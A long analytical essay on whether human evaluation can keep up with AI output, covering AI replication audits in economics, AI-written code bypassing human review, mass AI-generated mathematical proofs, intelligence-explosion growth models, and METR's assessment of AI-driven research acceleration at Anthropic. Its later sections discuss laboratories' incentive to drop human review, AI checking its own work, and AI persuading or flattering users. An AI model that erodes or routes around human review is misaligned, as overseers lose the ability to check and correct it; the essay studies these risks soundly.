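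Problems of some kind are common in economics. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had an AI rerun the published data and code of 4,452 articles from five leading journals. It flagged discrepancies in 78% of the articles or their appendices. In half of the 1,908 articles they tested for sensitivity to small changes in the data, removing a single unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. Many of the discrepancies may be trivial, so the 78% can't be compared with the audit's finding that 69% of the papers had a serious problem. But a long list of problems is not enough to show that two economists are unusually careless.

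Zucman called the promotion of the audit a hit job and pointed out that his and Saez's data and code are public (Kelkar 2026, *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*). The auditor had released neither. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who is hopeful about AI replication in general, argued that this was reason enough to ignore the audit, because people who replicate others' work must let others replicate theirs. He is right about the totals, which nobody can reproduce. But a complaint like the one about the British tax is right or wrong no matter who made it, so he goes too far if he also means to dismiss those.

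However, checking all 2,035 complaints at two hours each would take one person about two years of full-time work. AI has made both papers and criticisms easier to produce, and unchecked criticisms form their own backlog. Kelkar expects AI reviewing to work well when authors and critics cooperate, but to produce an endless stream of papers and replications when they are adversaries. In this case, economists from both sides could judge a random sample of the complaints and publish the share they uphold.

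### Software as a measured case

Feedback usually comes sooner in software than in economics, and companies record every change, so researchers can see how a jump in output affects reviewing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows 802 developers at a company that ordered them to double their output with AI. Their output did double as measured by pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews.

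AI came to write about 90% of these changes. The total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

These figures imply that people were reviewing more than twice as many changes as before. But for every 100 changes the company used to make, it now makes 310 in the same time, and the number with no human review has risen from about 11 to about 99. The company kept pace by routing work around its human reviewers, and some changes received automatic approval.

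The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, which is good evidence against a surge of obvious breakage. But if the share stayed constant while the number of changes tripled, the number of undone changes tripled too. Developers also undo a change only when they notice something wrong, and the count misses many bugs, service failures and code that has become harder to maintain. AI may also have received the safer tasks. When people did review AI-written changes, they left about 9% more comments, and those changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval.

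Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured output at a later stage, in a study that MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. At 180%, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

The extra code may have made each release better, or it may have been useless. Testing and deciding what to build may also have delayed releases. The number of releases can't show which of these happened, because one release may correct a typo and another may replace the whole program. Downloads are a closer measure of what users value, but they also depend on marketing and on people's limited time, and a much safer version of a program may attract no new users.

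In open-source projects, the amount of review depends heavily on who submits the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of the AI-written ones. This gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so it seems to come from a few very prolific people. The review rate for "fleet operators", apparently developers who run many AI agents, was already only about 50% before such agents were in use, and then fell below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) similarly finds that most changes made by a person and an AI together were closed without explicit review, though many of them may have been easy fixes.

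### The most exposed fields

Software can survive patchy review because many mistakes show up quickly and developers can undo them. Patchy review is riskier in fields where feedback takes years, replication is expensive, or experts cannot agree on a test.

A field may have only some of these problems. In theoretical physics, a well-defined calculation has a right answer, so a second calculation can expose an error in the first. The leading economics journals require authors to publish their data and code, so an AI can redo the arithmetic of thousands of articles, even if it cannot settle who bears the corporate tax. A bioethics article usually has nothing to rerun, so its referees have to judge the argument itself, and Wexler complains that AI makes weak arguments sound better.

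In laboratory and field research, an AI reviewer sees only what the researchers provide. Suppose a nutrition study followed 5,000 people for ten years. The reviewer could recompute every average in an afternoon but could not find out whether the participants ate what they said they ate. Invented data could pass the same checks if they were consistent enough. A new study might expose the problem but would take another ten years.

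The danger also depends on how soon people act on a result. Philosophers can argue about an unsound paper for decades without hurting anyone. Drug trials are slow and expensive, but regulators normally keep a new drug off the market until they have assessed its trials. Research on diets, teaching methods, management and social policy is probably most at risk, because feedback is slow, replication is expensive, and people can act on a paper the week it appears.

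Policy could reduce some of this exposure. Journals in these fields could require authors to share their data and code wherever privacy allows, as leading economics journals do. Governments could pay for independent replications of the few studies they are about to base a decision on.

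## Can people come to understand results after the fact?

People sometimes understand a theorem long after they accept it. Twenty-two years after the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, Thomas still thought mathematicians did not fully understand it. A delay like this does limited harm if it ends. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies published hundreds of proofs within weeks, and mathematicians began to find out whether their understanding would only be delayed or would fall further behind each year.

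### Hundreds of answers in one evening

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 372 results, each solving or making substantial progress on an open problem. OpenAI said a single AI agent had produced almost every result from a single prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). A month earlier, the Navier–Stokes solution had taken 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate that the new results cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 each.

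OpenAI counted 719 manuscripts and said it had formalised the main results of 300 of them, or about 42%, in Lean, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Leech and colleagues counted 722, probably including three that OpenAI withdrew within days because of a sign error. Another 14 needed repairs, which is normal for new mathematics. The company claimed complete solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it released nothing for more than nine in ten of them.

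If ten people need a year to master one important result, as in the earlier example, mastering the 372 results in this release would take roughly 3,720 person-years. The whole US academic community in research mathematics has roughly 8,000 people, according to *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026). They could master the release in about six months if they did no teaching or research of their own, but the next releases came much sooner than that.

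### First reactions

Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses over the next few days. Henry Wilton cared a lot about at least thirteen of the problems and expected to need months to check and digest the proofs. Nicholas Williams said that mathematicians had learned many new facts but would take a while to digest the papers, and that human understanding must always be the end goal. The Verge said in the headline of a report summarised by Signal Desk that mathematicians will need years. These were first guesses, since hardly anyone had read the papers.

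Roman Sauer already knew some of the ideas in both proofs when he read OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The solutions used his favourite trick, which replaces a geometric space with a layered object from another branch of mathematics, and drew on two papers that build on it.

Other proofs were much stranger. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, on OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately, and Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for most of her career. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Its citations were often irrelevant, and its central construction was a bizarre new code unlike any she knew.

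Aaronson thinks human understanding should remain central to mathematics, partly because it makes results useful. He argues that if the relevant experts understood the ideas in all 372 papers, they would do many new things with them, some of practical value. He concedes that people could leave both the understanding and the applications to AI. His argument therefore depends on people contributing something that AI would not, or on their wanting to keep deciding what mathematics is for.

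### Tao's order of digestion

On 20 November, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three new results in order of how "digested" they were. Two of them show that, with no outside force acting on a fluid, a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that the equations stop having a smooth solution after a finite time. One result is for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction, and the other is for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include it.

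| Result | What readers had on 20 November | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Blow-up for the Euler equations | A human-readable proof and a Lean version | Nothing that Tao mentions |
| Blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations | A Lean version and a technically readable paper with a broadly clear strategy | A proper, professionally written proof |
| Generalised Riemann hypothesis | An enormous Lean proof | A readable account, including the strategy |

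All three results had Lean proofs that a machine could check, but people understood them to very different degrees. The Navier–Stokes proof follows a route that experts had expected. It uses a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. A specialist can know this and still be unable to explain why the estimates work. Readers did not yet have an outline this clear for the Riemann proof. A first look suggested only that it draws on the full power of two large modern theories.

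Tao expected this last proof to take some time to digest but noted that readers could at least ask its human author, Alpöge, about it. Asking him should help less than usual, since he has not mastered all of the mathematics in it.

### Spoiled problems

Tao had given a more worrying example in early September, a few days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution. He said the problem had been on course to become a model of AI-assisted success, in which AI tools would help solve it and prepare the next round of progress. He now feared that a mostly AI-generated solution would contaminate the problem as a source of further advances.

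The answer itself has little practical use. Engineers and meteorologists already simulate fluids and know how far to trust their simulations, so a blow-up theorem would not change a weather forecast. The problem was valuable mainly because trying to solve it might produce new methods. If a machine publishes an opaque answer, mathematicians lose much of their reason to keep trying and gain few ideas in return. Wilton made a similar point about the October release, describing open problems as a resource, built up over decades or centuries, that gives a field its structure and a way to measure progress.

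Juhász and Aaronson both object to protecting problems from AI. In Proofs and Prompts, Juhász complains that critics often confuse their fears for their jobs with the aim of research. Aaronson argues that anyone may try to solve a mathematical problem, and that no ban could work once everyone with a subscription has the same abilities. These are good arguments against a ban, but they don't show that Tao was wrong about what is lost when a solution is opaque.

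An answer can also help people who are still looking for a better proof. Moshkovitz thinks there may be a more natural proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, using a code she already knows. She can now look for it without worrying that the conjecture is false. Work on the Navier–Stokes equations also continued after OpenAI's proof, and the proof on Tao's list appeared about ten weeks later. But its authors used AI heavily and may have begun before OpenAI's proof appeared, so this is weak evidence that the problem will keep producing ideas.

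### A machine's proof made simpler

The best evidence that people can catch up comes from theoretical computer science. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and for decades nobody found a method faster by more than a slowly growing factor. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the standard method takes about n³ steps for n points. Computer scientists had conjectured that no method could substantially lower either exponent, and they used these conjectures to argue that many other problems are hard.

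In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both conjectures with an algorithm that Claude had discovered. The algorithm lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than n², and the constants the formulas omit are enormous, so nobody will use the method in practice. The result matters because it shows that the supposed barriers do not exist.

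Claude's original proof was hard to read. It reinvented known steps, omitted many citations and used unnecessary algebraic language. It also gave only a randomised algorithm. Alman and Vassilevska Williams removed the randomness, extended the method to a potentially harder problem and rewrote the main argument for non-experts. They left out slightly faster versions because these were much more complicated. They also worked out the algorithm's consequences for dozens of related problems. Researchers had spent years proving statements of the form "a fast method for B would give a fast method for A", mostly as evidence that B was hard. Once B had a fast method, each of these proofs gave a faster method for A.

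Nine days later, Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, published a simpler version with weaker exponents. Both papers reduce the problems to multiplying two tables of numbers when only some entries of the answer are wanted. Each entry is a sum of products such as p₁q₁ + p₂q₂. Karingula and Lovett start from an identity found by Arnold Schönhage, which holds if p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂:

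p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ = Σⱼ [(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ] − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃)

The sum runs over j = 1, 2 and 3. Each bracket expands to (x₁ + x₂)yⱼ + x₁qⱼ + pⱼqⱼ. When we add the three brackets, the first terms cancel the product at the end, the second terms add up to zero because the q's do, and the third terms add up to p₁q₁ + p₂q₂.

A good undergraduate could follow this identity in an afternoon. It replaces two multiplications with seven, but six of the seven can be shared between entries. The x's and y's can be anything, and Karingula and Lovett choose them so that each of the six products in the brackets serves k different entries. Only the seventh belongs to a single entry. Computing every entry therefore takes 1 + 6/k multiplications per entry, or about 1.07 instead of 2 when k = 81. The rest of the proof repeats the trick on smaller and smaller blocks and counts how much sharing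 remains when only some entries are wanted.

This case was unusually favourable. Anthropic gave the proof to two leading experts before publication, so the public received the result and a readable account together, and the dates don't show how long the experts needed. The experts were also very close to the idea already. They had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed, and the proof completed their plan. Vassilevska Williams later gave two public Claude models some unpublished notes from 2023 and two older papers. Both models found the key algorithm after two prompts, one of them in under an hour. Without the notes, neither managed even the first step in three attempts.

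Human review of a second result from the same month started more slowly. On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for n variables so that a list of simple conditions all hold, and the hypothesis is that the time any method needs to solve it grows exponentially with n. A month later, the only organised human review was run by three academics whom OpenAI had recruited, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). The preprint site Hexagon labels Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) as "primarily AI-generated text", with human understanding of "some parts".

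### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess offers a more direct test of whether experts can learn ideas from a machine. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became far stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched the program's internal activity for concepts that people might not know.

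The researchers first searched for patterns, which they called concepts, that separated the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected. They kept the concepts that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. To test whether each concept could be taught, they showed examples of it to a weaker version of the program and checked whether that version played better in new positions. Finally, they chose chess positions that illustrated the concepts that passed this test.

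Four leading grandmasters chose moves in a set of positions without help, then studied AlphaZero's choices in a second set, and finally chose moves in a third set that used the same concepts. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often in the third set than in the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points. They had seen its moves and continuations but no explanation in words.

The study shows that the best human players can learn some of a superhuman system's ideas. But only four players took part, each saw few positions, and the smallest gain could easily be luck. Schut and colleagues had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. They had also removed the concepts that a weaker program could not learn, so the results are little help in estimating how many of AlphaZero's ideas people could ever learn. The findings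 also may not apply to proofs, which can take months to study, while a chess position takes minutes.

### What decides whether people catch up

Length is the most obvious obstacle, but it may be temporary. Within five days, Sernau's compact edition cut the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000, which a person could read full-time in roughly five weeks at ten seconds a line. Much of a machine's first proof may therefore be padding that another machine can remove. But someone who read every line of the short version would know that each step follows and might still not understand the proof's overall plan.

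How far a result is from known ideas probably matters more. Sauer recognised a favourite trick, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams recognised an approach they had already tried, but Moshkovitz had to learn a new kind of object from a badly written paper. Experts should usually be able to catch up if machines mostly combine existing methods, but if machines increasingly build on their own inventions, people will have to master several earlier proofs before they can understand each new one. The October release already contains such chains. One of its most important papers, on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new results from the same release.

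A person who can explain a result can save readers much of this work. Thurston's second field thrived partly because he explained how he thought. OpenAI's papers name no authors, so readers have nobody to ask which steps are important and which are routine. The company published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results.

AI can do part of the guide's job. When Moshkovitz could not find the basic properties of the new code, she asked OpenAI's Astra, which assembled them from claims scattered across the paper. Karingula and Lovett used a large group of AI agents to look for simplifications. The mathematician Idrissi (2026) writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that he also has models explain unfamiliar mathematics. He asks two or three others to find mistakes in any promising argument, then reads it critically himself because the models' errors are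 not independent. This takes effort, and a reader in a hurry can easily stop at the first fluent summary.

AI explanations could still do more than anything else to help people understand the results, because no other help can grow as fast as the output. If they cut the time needed to master a result from ten person-years to one, mastering the October release would take 372 person-years instead of 3,720. No experiment has yet measured how much time they save on research-level proofs.

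Finally, understanding results after the fact requires people who want to do the work. In *100+ reactions*, Henry Bradford worries that bright young people may no longer have enough incentive to spend years learning the subject. Experts quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) also expect the upheaval to affect graduate students most. If fewer people train, fewer will be able to work through the growing backlog of results.

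Braverman replies that mathematicians can decide what to reward. Proving a hard theorem used to bring recognition almost automatically, but now that proofs are easy to produce, he thinks the community should openly choose what it values. He says moving the goalposts is part of a mathematician's job and isn't hypocritical, because the importance of a theorem was always a human judgment. For instance, a department could give as much credit for a clear explanation of a machine's proof as it once gave for a new theorem. This seems feasible, because universities already control hiring and promotion. It would be harder to persuade a student to spend three years explaining a result that a better one may replace before the thesis is finished.

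New results can arrive before people have understood the earlier ones. OpenAI's October release included a 199-page proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a big step towards the Riemann hypothesis. A proof of the full hypothesis followed 45 days later. The October release also included a slightly faster method for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that on 24 November, OpenAI posted a much larger improvement and a proof that it is essentially the best possible. He assumes that such proofs are correct unless he hears otherwise, and says it might take years to understand them.

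Readers who had spent those weeks on the October papers may not have wasted their time, because a method can remain useful for longer than the theorem it first proved. Leech and colleagues had found a follow-up paper to the 7/8 result within four days. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a smaller OpenAI release from August, says that the company's AI-generated disproof of a geometry conjecture in May had already inspired further work.

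### How to tell a lag from a loss

So far, people have come to understand individual results after the fact, but new results have arrived faster than people can work through them all. The backlog could shrink or grow. There are only so many famous open problems, so releases may slow down once machines have solved most of the ones they can. But machines might also start to pose and answer their own questions, and then the supply of problems would have no obvious limit.

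The most useful measurement would be the time from a result's release to the first readable account by someone who understands it. To test understanding as well as writing, an expert who did not write the account should be able to present the argument without AI and say where it would fail if an assumption changed. It would be even better to test whether readers can use the idea on a new problem, as in the last stage of the chess experiment.

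Researchers would need to track every important result in a release, including those that nobody has explained. Suppose experts explain 40 of the 372 results within three months and never explain the rest. The average delay for the explained results would be at most three months, even though people would have understood only 11% of the release.

They would also need to compare releases from different years. Suppose machines produce 372 important results every year and people come to understand 100. After five years, 1,360 would be waiting. If people took them in order, a new result would wait nearly 14 years. If people always chose the newest results, they would still understand the ones they reached within months, but they might never read the others. A survey of recently understood results would then miss the backlog.

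Understanding is only lagging if half of each year's important results have a good explanation within, say, two years, and this period does not lengthen for later years. It is falling behind if the period keeps lengthening or the share of results that people ever understand keeps shrinking. The count could exclude results that better ones have replaced, once someone has checked whether their methods are worth keeping.

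Hexagon's labels could supply some of the data if the site recorded when each label changed and asked outside experts to confirm the change. The October release was only two months old in early December, so even a complete record could not yet show which way the trend is going. The 2027 results will be more informative, especially those that no company gives to a leading expert before publication.

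## Would an intelligence explosion outrun human evaluation?

Mathematicians fell behind in the autumn of 2026 without a full intelligence explosion. An explosion would make falling behind more likely in every field, because more capable systems would produce more of everything. People also have to evaluate each new AI system, to decide whether it is safe to use and does what its makers intended. In an explosion, where each system helps to build the next, they would have less and less time to decide.

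### When progress feeds on itself

Such a loop speeds up only if research effort grows faster than ideas get harder to find. Let A be the quality of a laboratory's AI software, meaning the capability the laboratory gets from a fixed amount of computing power. Let r be the number of times A doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. If good ideas run out quickly, r is small.

Now suppose AI does all the research, and computing power stays the same. Each time A doubles, the laboratory has twice as much research labour. But the next doubling of A needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last one did, so it takes

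2^(1/r)/2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. If r is above 1, this is less than one and every doubling comes sooner than the one before. If r is below 1, progress continues but slows down. In the growth equation from the first section, e equals 1 − 1/r, so the explosive case is the same in both.

| r | Length of first doubling | Length of fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
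| 1.2 | 12 months | 7.6 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 3 months |

This version of the condition assumes that research needs only thinking. AI researchers also need a lot of computing power to test their ideas by training models. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses, for a related purpose, a simple model in which labour and computing power matter equally. In that model, doubling the labour multiplies research effort by only about 1.4, so if computing power stays fixed, r has to exceed 2 before progress accelerates. With r at 1.2, the fifth doubling would take about 30 months instead of 7.6. Better software might reduce the computing power that experiments need, which would lower the threshold for r, and in practice computing power doesn't stay fixed, because laboratories keep buying chips.

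It is hard to measure r well enough to settle the matter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability about threefold a year. To illustrate with invented growth rates, if the total research effort behind this grew 2.5-fold a year, r would be about 1.2, and if it grew fourfold, r would be about 0.8. Finding the true rate requires deciding how many new programmers equal one excellent researcher, and how much computing power equals either. A reasonable change in those judgments can move r from above 1 to below 1, which changes the prediction from an explosion to a slowdown.

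### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can substitute for human researchers. Their forecast does not depend on r being above 1. They expect this pace even without a software feedback loop and even if laboratories soon stop adding computing power.

Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. Together, these trends let developers run about 25 times as many copies each year. If AI research effort one day equaled all human research effort and the trend continued for another year, the combined total would rise from twice the human effort to about 26 times it. They think 25-fold is probably an underestimate,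 because developers could also use the gains to run smarter models.

More effort does not bring proportionally more progress, for the reasons Thorstad gives, and slow experiments still limit the pace of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this, and expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up much more than particle physics or drug development.

To show what such a pace would be like, they imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The first people walk on the Moon in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in 1926, and the first atomic bomb explodes about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been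 quite different and much riskier.

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about progress speeding up tenfold because people would not speed up with it. If people's thoughts sped up too, history would just run faster. They suggest imagining the same century at its normal pace, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Evaluation would fall behind in the same way. A referee who takes six months over a paper would return the report after the equivalent of five years of progress at today's pace, and by then the paper might be obsolete even if it was correct.

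### Disruption or collapse?

"Epistemic disruption" is one of about a dozen challenges that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect from an intelligence explosion. *Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse*, a revised version of *Beware epistemic collapse*, lists the dangers they have in mind. AI may become persuasive enough to talk people into falsehoods, and people may react by rejecting even valid arguments. New ideologies may spread quickly. People may also ignore a discovery that should change their plans, perhaps one as important as the discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun.

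Even so, MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI's effect on human reasoning will probably be positive overall. AI can check facts and arguments for anyone who asks, and advise people on difficult decisions. It can also make forecasts, and a system with a good public record on questions that have since been settled may earn trust on controversial ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think users will prefer honest models, so developers will have a reason to build them.

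According to the essay, these tools probably would not work during an intelligence explosion. Fact-checking helps people who already agree on what counts as evidence. A forecaster needs time to build a track record, and there would not be enough of it. Users may choose the AI that flatters them over the one that corrects them, as many already do with social media. The essay notes that only about 41% of people accept evolution, more than a century and a half after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. The result could be "epistemic collapse", in which society loses any shared way of deciding what is true.

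In a revised version of the essay, the author retreated from parts of this, calling much of its language "overly dramatic" and not reasoned carefully enough. The author is still 70% confident that an explosion would bring some kind of collapse, but only 30% confident in the specific arguments. The two figures are compatible, since a collapse could happen in a way the essay does not describe. In March 2026 the author added that new proposals for AI tools to support collective reasoning looked very promising, and that society could probably avoid a collapse if it managed to build them.

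A reader commenting on the essay objects that people hold wild beliefs mostly where being wrong doesn't hurt them. This is a better objection than any the author concedes. Someone can be wrong about the age of the Earth for a lifetime without suffering for it, while hardly anyone is wrong about which side of the road to drive on. The reader adds that people already defer to others on most questions, and that anyone willing to make the effort can examine a source's reasoning and warn others if it is bad.

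This is a good reason to expect that people would not become hopelessly confused in ordinary life. It is less reassuring in fields where feedback is slow, such as nutrition and economic policy. Examining a source's reasoning also becomes harder when there is ten times as much of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse's optimism about forecasting has a similar limit. A forecasting record on questions that were settled within months is weaker evidence about a policy whose effects take decades. AI will therefore probably help most on questions with quick feedback, where people need help least.

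### Speed against review

Human review would slow an intelligence explosion. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects its engineers to stop writing code and only review it. If they cannot review code as quickly as the company's AI, Claude, produces it, human review "will become the bottleneck to AI development". By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

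Suppose human review takes 5% of the time needed to develop each new AI system, and nothing can make it faster. By the bottleneck limit, development can then become at most twenty times faster, however fast the AI works. A laboratory pays very little for review at first, but the price rises as AI speeds up everything else:

| Speed of the AI's part of the work | Total speed-up with review | Review's share of the time | Gain from dropping review |
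|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 1 | 5% | 1.05 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 6.9 | 34% | 1.5 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 16.8 | 84% | 6.3 times faster |
| 1,000 times faster | 19.6 | 98% | 54 times faster |

A laboratory that stops reviewing its AI systems today gains only about 5% in speed, too little to justify risking a scandal. If AI were a hundred times faster, that laboratory would overtake every competitor that still reviewed its systems. The temptation to skip review is therefore greatest when the systems are most capable and a mistake would do the most harm. A company can easily keep its promise to involve humans now, so its good record so far is weak evidence of how it would behave later.

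The ceiling on the pace of progress is still very high. At twenty times the present pace, a century of progress would take five years, half as long as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's already alarming scenario. A laboratory that always reviewed its systems could get nearly everything people hope for from AI, at most a few years later than it would have without review. The pressure to go faster comes mainly from competitors.

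Anthropic describes this pressure in its own plans. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October prospectus as making "closing the loop", or having AI build its successors, the core of its business plan. The company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. On Mowshowitz's reading, it will not slow down alone. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause. The two positions are consistent because a company that stops to review bears all of the disadvantage while everybody shares the benefit, so each company would like a rule that binds them all.

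Laboratories can make the choice somewhat easier by hiring more reviewers or reviewing fewer systems. More reviewers help with work that people can divide up, but not with a test that has to run for two weeks or a judgment that requires one person to weigh all the findings. If people examined only every tenth system, the ceiling would rise from twentyfold to 200-fold, but a flaw in the first system could pass to nine successors before anyone looked. By then, the flawed systems would have written the tools the reviewers used.

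The most likely response is to let AI do more of the reviewing. An automated Claude reviewer already reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code. A test on old code found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website. Human engineers had let all of those bugs through, so this is an improvement. But as Claude comes to write nearly all the code, it will also be checking its own work, which is worrying given the evidence on correlated errors. Using AI to assist human judgment may be safer, but keeping a person in the process also keeps some of the delay.

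A reviewer can also take part without understanding much of the work. One Anthropic employee, quoted in the essay, described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". If reviewers approve work in that condition, their review slows the laboratory without removing the danger.

Researchers are also delegating more of the judgment that review depends on. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had made a wrong choice and asked models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, compared the models' suggestions with the researchers' choices. The best model's suggestion was better 51% of the time in November 2025, and a newer model's was better 64% of the time by April 2026. The comparison favours the models, because Anthropic selected only moments when people had gone wrong and used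 another Claude as the judge. But the models improved at one of the few jobs that Anthropic still expects people to do better.

### How fast AI research is speeding up

The best outside measurement comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing.

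METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It relied partly on an index combining scores from many tests, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The estimate also depends on how the scores are analysed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR says the drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to tests than other companies' models.

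METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

If progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains that AI systems improve through both better software and more computing power, and AI has sped up only the software. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures for 2025, computing power for training grew 4.5-fold a year, or about 2.2 doublings, and software improvements added about 3.2. For the total to double from 5.3 to 10.7 while computing power grew at the same rate, software would have to supply 8.5 doublings a year, about 2.7 times as many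 as before.

Cotra uses a range of two to three. If labour and computing power matter equally in research, researchers' labour must increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. This gives her estimate some support, but less than it seems to, because people are poor at judging how much faster a tool makes them. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May, it criticised the company for relying on a small staff survey of this kind, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

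### A measurement that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's November report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster, which is sensible because publishing it would intensify the race between them. But as a result, the most important public estimate of AI-driven research rests mainly on evidence the public has not seen. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing parts include METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether METR looked hard enough for them.

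This chain of trust meets Hardwig's standard because it ends with people who saw the evidence, METR's staff. They took no payment from Anthropic and had the right to say when a conclusion depended on something the company had removed. However, METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Other experts would be most useful for interpreting this kind of evidence, but they cannot see it.

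An earlier disagreement shows how much can depend on a company's wording. Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but also said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

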